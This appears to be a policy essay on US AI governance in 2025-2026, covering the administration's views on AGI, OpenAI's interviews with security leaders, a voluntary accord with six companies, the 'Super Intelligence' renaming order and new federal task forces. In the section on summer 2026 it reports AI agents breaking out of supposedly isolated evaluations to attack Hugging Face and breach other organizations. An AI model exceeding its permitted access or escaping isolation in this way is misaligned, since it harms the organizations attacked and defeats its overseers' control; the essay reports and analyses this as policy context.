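The Trump administration's early AI policy did not depend on AGI being close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction" and harmful. Transformer reported that David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sacks also disagreed with Sullivan, because he thought it better for China to run its AI on American chips than to be pushed into making its own.

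The administration's AI Action Plan sought "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology, which resembles Schmidt and Xu's argument for spreading today's AI. Their essay cannot have inspired the plan, because the plan came out in July 2025 and the essay in August. Sacks, Krishnan and others in the administration came from technology investing, where winning customers is the usual measure of success, and would probably have reached the same view without reading Schmidt.

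Doubts about AGI also made the commission's proposed Manhattan Project and MAIM unlikely to appeal to the White House in 2025, even though the two proposals conflicted. An official who thinks AGI is far off has no reason to fund a crash program for it or to threaten Chinese data centers.

### What security leaders told OpenAI

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) reports on interviews that OpenAI staff held with senior national security leaders. None of the leaders was confident of predicting the future or knowing the best course. Many thought the decisive question was whether armed forces could absorb the technology. Danzig compared a military that cannot do so to someone facing a feast with his "jaw wired shut".

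Shanahan described leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought officials lacked "visceral belief" more than information. If that is right, another essay on AGI would change few minds, and an afternoon using a frontier model might change more. RAND's crisis exercises and the Pentagon's sandboxes could help in the same way.

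OpenAI sells AI to government agencies, so it benefits from a finding that they should adopt more AI and work closely with technology companies. Danzig and Shanahan had made similar points elsewhere, so the company probably didn't distort their views. But because the interviewers chose whom to quote, the interviews can't show how common those views are.

Pruet and his co-authors cite *Superintelligence Strategy* as part of the debate, alongside RAND's work and two widely read scenarios of rapid progress. They do not present its proposal as the experts' recommendation, and they find no consensus in the national security community on what a future with powerful AI requires.

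### The accord and the incidents of summer 2026

The White House was already paying attention to AI security before that summer's incidents became public. In a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it addressed the subject while promising not to "stifle" innovation through burdensome regulation.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

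On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

The accord looks more like a response to these incidents, and to the companies' own proposals, than to any former official's work. Its provision for external auditors is close to what Amodei had offered two weeks earlier. Ball and Buchanan had asked for safety audits in May, but wanted them to be mandatory. The accord's closest precedent is the voluntary 2023 pledge that Kissinger and Allison welcomed.

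### "Super intelligence" as an official term

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). He said he made the change because frontier systems had outgrown the old term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition.

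The change is not evidence that Schmidt and his co-authors persuaded the president. They reserve the word for systems far beyond today's, while an agency following the order would use it for a chatbot that answers questions about passports. The word will therefore suddenly appear more often in government documents after September 2026, whether or not interest in MAIM has grown.

### The dialogue with China and the Super Intelligence Force

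Trump and Xi agreed on their AI dialogue in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt it. The incident channel announced in September is more likely to have been a response, since it is meant for that kind of event. Kissinger, Allison and Sullivan had also recommended regular talks, but the two governments could have copied the Geneva talks of 2024 rather than followed their advice.

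Trump has been inconsistent about the purpose of the dialogue. Four days after his government announced the channel, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. A president who rejects joint rules may still find an incident channel useful, but it is much less than the negotiated limits Kissinger wanted.

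On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. In a post quoted by Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump presented the force as a follow-up to the accord, though he had promised an AI task force a month earlier.

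Clayton's group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. It will also review how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. This review closely fits the summer's incidents and overlaps with the crisis planning that Mitre, Chorev and Predd urged, although they wanted plans for emergencies that no current law anticipates.

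The group will consult religious organizations as well as AI companies, which faintly recalls Kissinger's 2018 request for a presidential commission on what AI would do to the human condition. Clayton sounds more like an advocate of racing. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

The Justice Department followed by announcing its own task force on November 5. The task force will coordinate investigations and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It shares an aim with the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but prosecutors usually act after someone has misused a system.

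If Clayton's 120 days began with the announcement, his report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of its report. Both deadlines fall after a new Congress takes office, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies.
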